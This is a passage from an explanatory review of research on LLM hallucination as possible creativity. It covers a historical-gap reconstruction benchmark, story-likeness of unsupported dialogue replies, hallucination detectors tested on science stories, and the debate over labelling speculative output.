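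They could not do the same for models with private training data, such as GPT-5. OLMo 2 did about as well as most similar models, which suggests that memory gave the others no large advantage. That comparison did not include GPT-5, which had the highest score.

A program scored the answers by comparing the meaning of each model's sentence with that of the hidden one, accepting it if the similarity was above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to best match a history student's judgments of whether pairs of events told roughly the same story. The table shows the share of answers accepted under four prompts when the model was also told what type of event was missing.

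| Model | Plain instructions | Urgent appeal to a historian | Storytelling historian | Asked for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 55.5% | 58.0% | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 48.4% | 34.3% | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 38.5% | 58.8% | 33.7% | 24.5% |

The highest score in the study was 59.7%, and most models scored below 50%. Models did best on jobs and appointments (45%) and worst on beliefs and changes of mind (25%), which leave fewer traces in the surrounding events. Raising the temperature to 1.2 lowered scores by only about 2 points on average.

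Sui and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that steering models towards hallucination reliably improves their answers. Asking for a false answer lowered every model's score, and an urgent appeal raised the smaller OLMo model's score by 20 points but lowered the larger one's by 14. The most dependable prompt told the model to use a document it did not have, but the prompt also gave the document's title and year, which could account for some of the gain.

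It is also unclear how much skill a score of 50% requires, because a vague guess may pass if it broadly resembles the hidden event. The scores need a trivial baseline for comparison, such as restating the event before the gap.

A larger problem is that the test uses events the archive preserved. Hartman is concerned with events nobody recorded, which may differ from the recorded ones in ways a model can't learn from surviving documents. A real gap also has no hidden sentence to compare with, so a historian couldn't know whether a plausible sentence was among the 60% or the 40%.

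The prompts make this harder because they ask for one sentence "with no additional commentary", and two of them tell the model to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". The resulting sentence has the same form as the documented events around it. This suits an automatic test but is the opposite of Hartman's rule about speculation. Sui and colleagues say that in practice a model should offer several possibilities, and they list tracking the origin of each claim as future work.

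### Are hallucinations more like stories?

The project grew out of an earlier argument that hallucination has some value. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) point out that people also fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible stories, and that stories help them make sense of events. The researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination"; in psychiatry, confabulation means producing a false memory without intending to deceive.

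They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three sets of dialogue.

| Dialogue data | Unsupported | Partly unsupported | No unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

Unsupported replies were more story-like in all three sets, but the first row, FaithDial, is weak evidence about language models because its unsupported replies are the originals that crowdworkers wrote for Wizard of Wikipedia. Many of them are personal disclosures, which naturally resemble stories more than encyclopedia facts do. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the unsupported replies, the difference is only about a tenth of the normal variation between replies.

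The paper also reports that more story-like replies tended to be more coherent, but this link explains well under 1% of the variation in coherence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether readers benefit. The finding therefore only weakly supports the idea that hallucination is useful, though it fits the evidence that story writing and factual errors share some mechanisms inside a model.

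### Science papers retold as stories

A writer retelling a scientific paper for the public has to add things that are not in it, such as comparisons with everyday life. In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) built a system that turns papers into stories for different audiences, then tried several hallucination detectors on the stories.

One story was about HERMES, a program that outlines organs and other structures in medical images. The story compared the program to Hermes, the swift messenger of the Greek gods. It also expanded the abbreviation FM to "flash memory", but the paper used FM for "foundation models", meaning large general-purpose AI models. A detector that searched for technical terms and compared sentences flagged the harmless reference to the god and missed the wrong expansion of FM.

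In the terms used for dialogue, the statement that Hermes was a messenger god is extrinsic and true, while "flash memory" is intrinsic and false. The detector looked for terms without close support in the paper, which is a poor way to tell these cases apart. Other methods also failed, but in different ways.

| Method | Main problem in these stories |
|---|---|
| Flag capitalised words absent from the paper | Flagged "AI" if the paper said "artificial intelligence" |
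| Rewrite the passage several times and flag ideas that do not persist | Flagged metaphors and plain-language explanations |
| Use a small Qwen model as judge | Missed invented affiliations and flagged names that were in the paper |
| Use GPT-5.1 as judge | Closer to human judgment, but flagged harmless context |
| Flag people and organisations absent from the paper | Missed false scientific claims |

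Argese and colleagues inspected the stories by hand and did not report how often each method failed, so their results show kinds of error but cannot precisely rank the methods. They chose the last method for their overall quality measure, StoryScore, because it behaved consistently and did not penalise metaphors.

This check makes up only 10% of StoryScore because the researchers did not trust any detector enough to give it more weight. The other 90% covers things such as overlap with the paper, repetition and stray instructions in the text. A story in which every name was invented would therefore lose only 0.1 out of 1, and "flash memory" would probably not lower the score at all.

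In their own results, extra training raised the system's average StoryScore from 0.56 to 0.79, but the share of names that the check counted as invented also rose, from 4.3% to 7.5%. Nearly nine tenths of the score's improvement came from removing stray instructions. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss the rise in invented names.

### The case for invention and the case for caution

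Several researchers argue that developers should not try to remove every hallucination. *Reframing Hallucination*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that penalising every departure from known facts suppresses the exploration that discovery needs, and it distinguishes output that is inconsistent with the facts from output that is new. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) cites work by Yuan and Färber in which hallucinated text improved models' performance on drug discovery tasks. Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, adds a reasoning step that looks for the best explanation and checks it against constraints. He reports that this repairs flawed explanations and produces more inventions that are feasible and non-trivial.

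The StoryScore examples support part of this argument. A detector that rejects every unsupported claim would reject the comparison with Hermes and every new hypothesis.

In their survey, Shi and colleagues caution that a seemingly original report may contain claims that nobody can verify, or connections between sources that the model made up. These flaws are harder to notice in answers to open-ended questions, because such questions have no single right answer, and judges who score originality may reward them. Shi and colleagues warn that such reports could spread serious errors through academic work.

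The two sides disagree less about what to do than their language suggests. Galitsky's gains come from checking and repairing a model's ideas, which Shi and colleagues also want. Their survey proposes stating in advance how each claim could be tested, linking claims to sources, and removing sources one at a time to see which claims depend on them. It also suggests planting false information to measure how often a system turns it into an impressive but wrong result. The survey does not test how well these proposals work together.

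The dispute is also partly about what "hallucination" means. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a claim whose truth is unknown is not a hallucination, so an untested hypothesis would not count as one if the model presented it as a hypothesis. Presenting the same idea as an established finding would add the false claim that someone had established it. This adds no scientific value and can mislead, which favours keeping the inventions but being strict about how a model presents them.

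### What needs a label, and for whom

A general warning that a text may contain speculation is not enough, because it doesn't identify the speculative sentences. Readers need different information depending on what they already know.

- *Proposed concepts.* A specialist needs to see which parts are established, with sources, and which are conjecture. A reader outside the field also needs to know whether anyone has tested the idea, since that reader is in the position of the user who accepts good and bad proposals at the same rate.
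- *Historical gaps.* A historian needs the records behind a reconstruction and the alternatives that fit them equally well. A museum visitor needs to know that the event is a reconstruction at all.
- *Science stories.* Readers recognise a comparison with a Greek god as a comparison, so it needs no label. "Flash memory" needs correction, because labelling it as creative would not make it an acceptable description of the program.

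Users who ask for role-play need no label on each line, because they already know that the character is invented.

In historical reconstructions, the label marking an event as invented also has to stay attached to the sentence describing it. Someone who copies the event from a timeline into an encyclopedia or database may leave out the label. Later readers would then see what looks like an ordinary biographical fact, with few other records to contradict it. A language model trained on that text would learn the event in the same way as a documented one.
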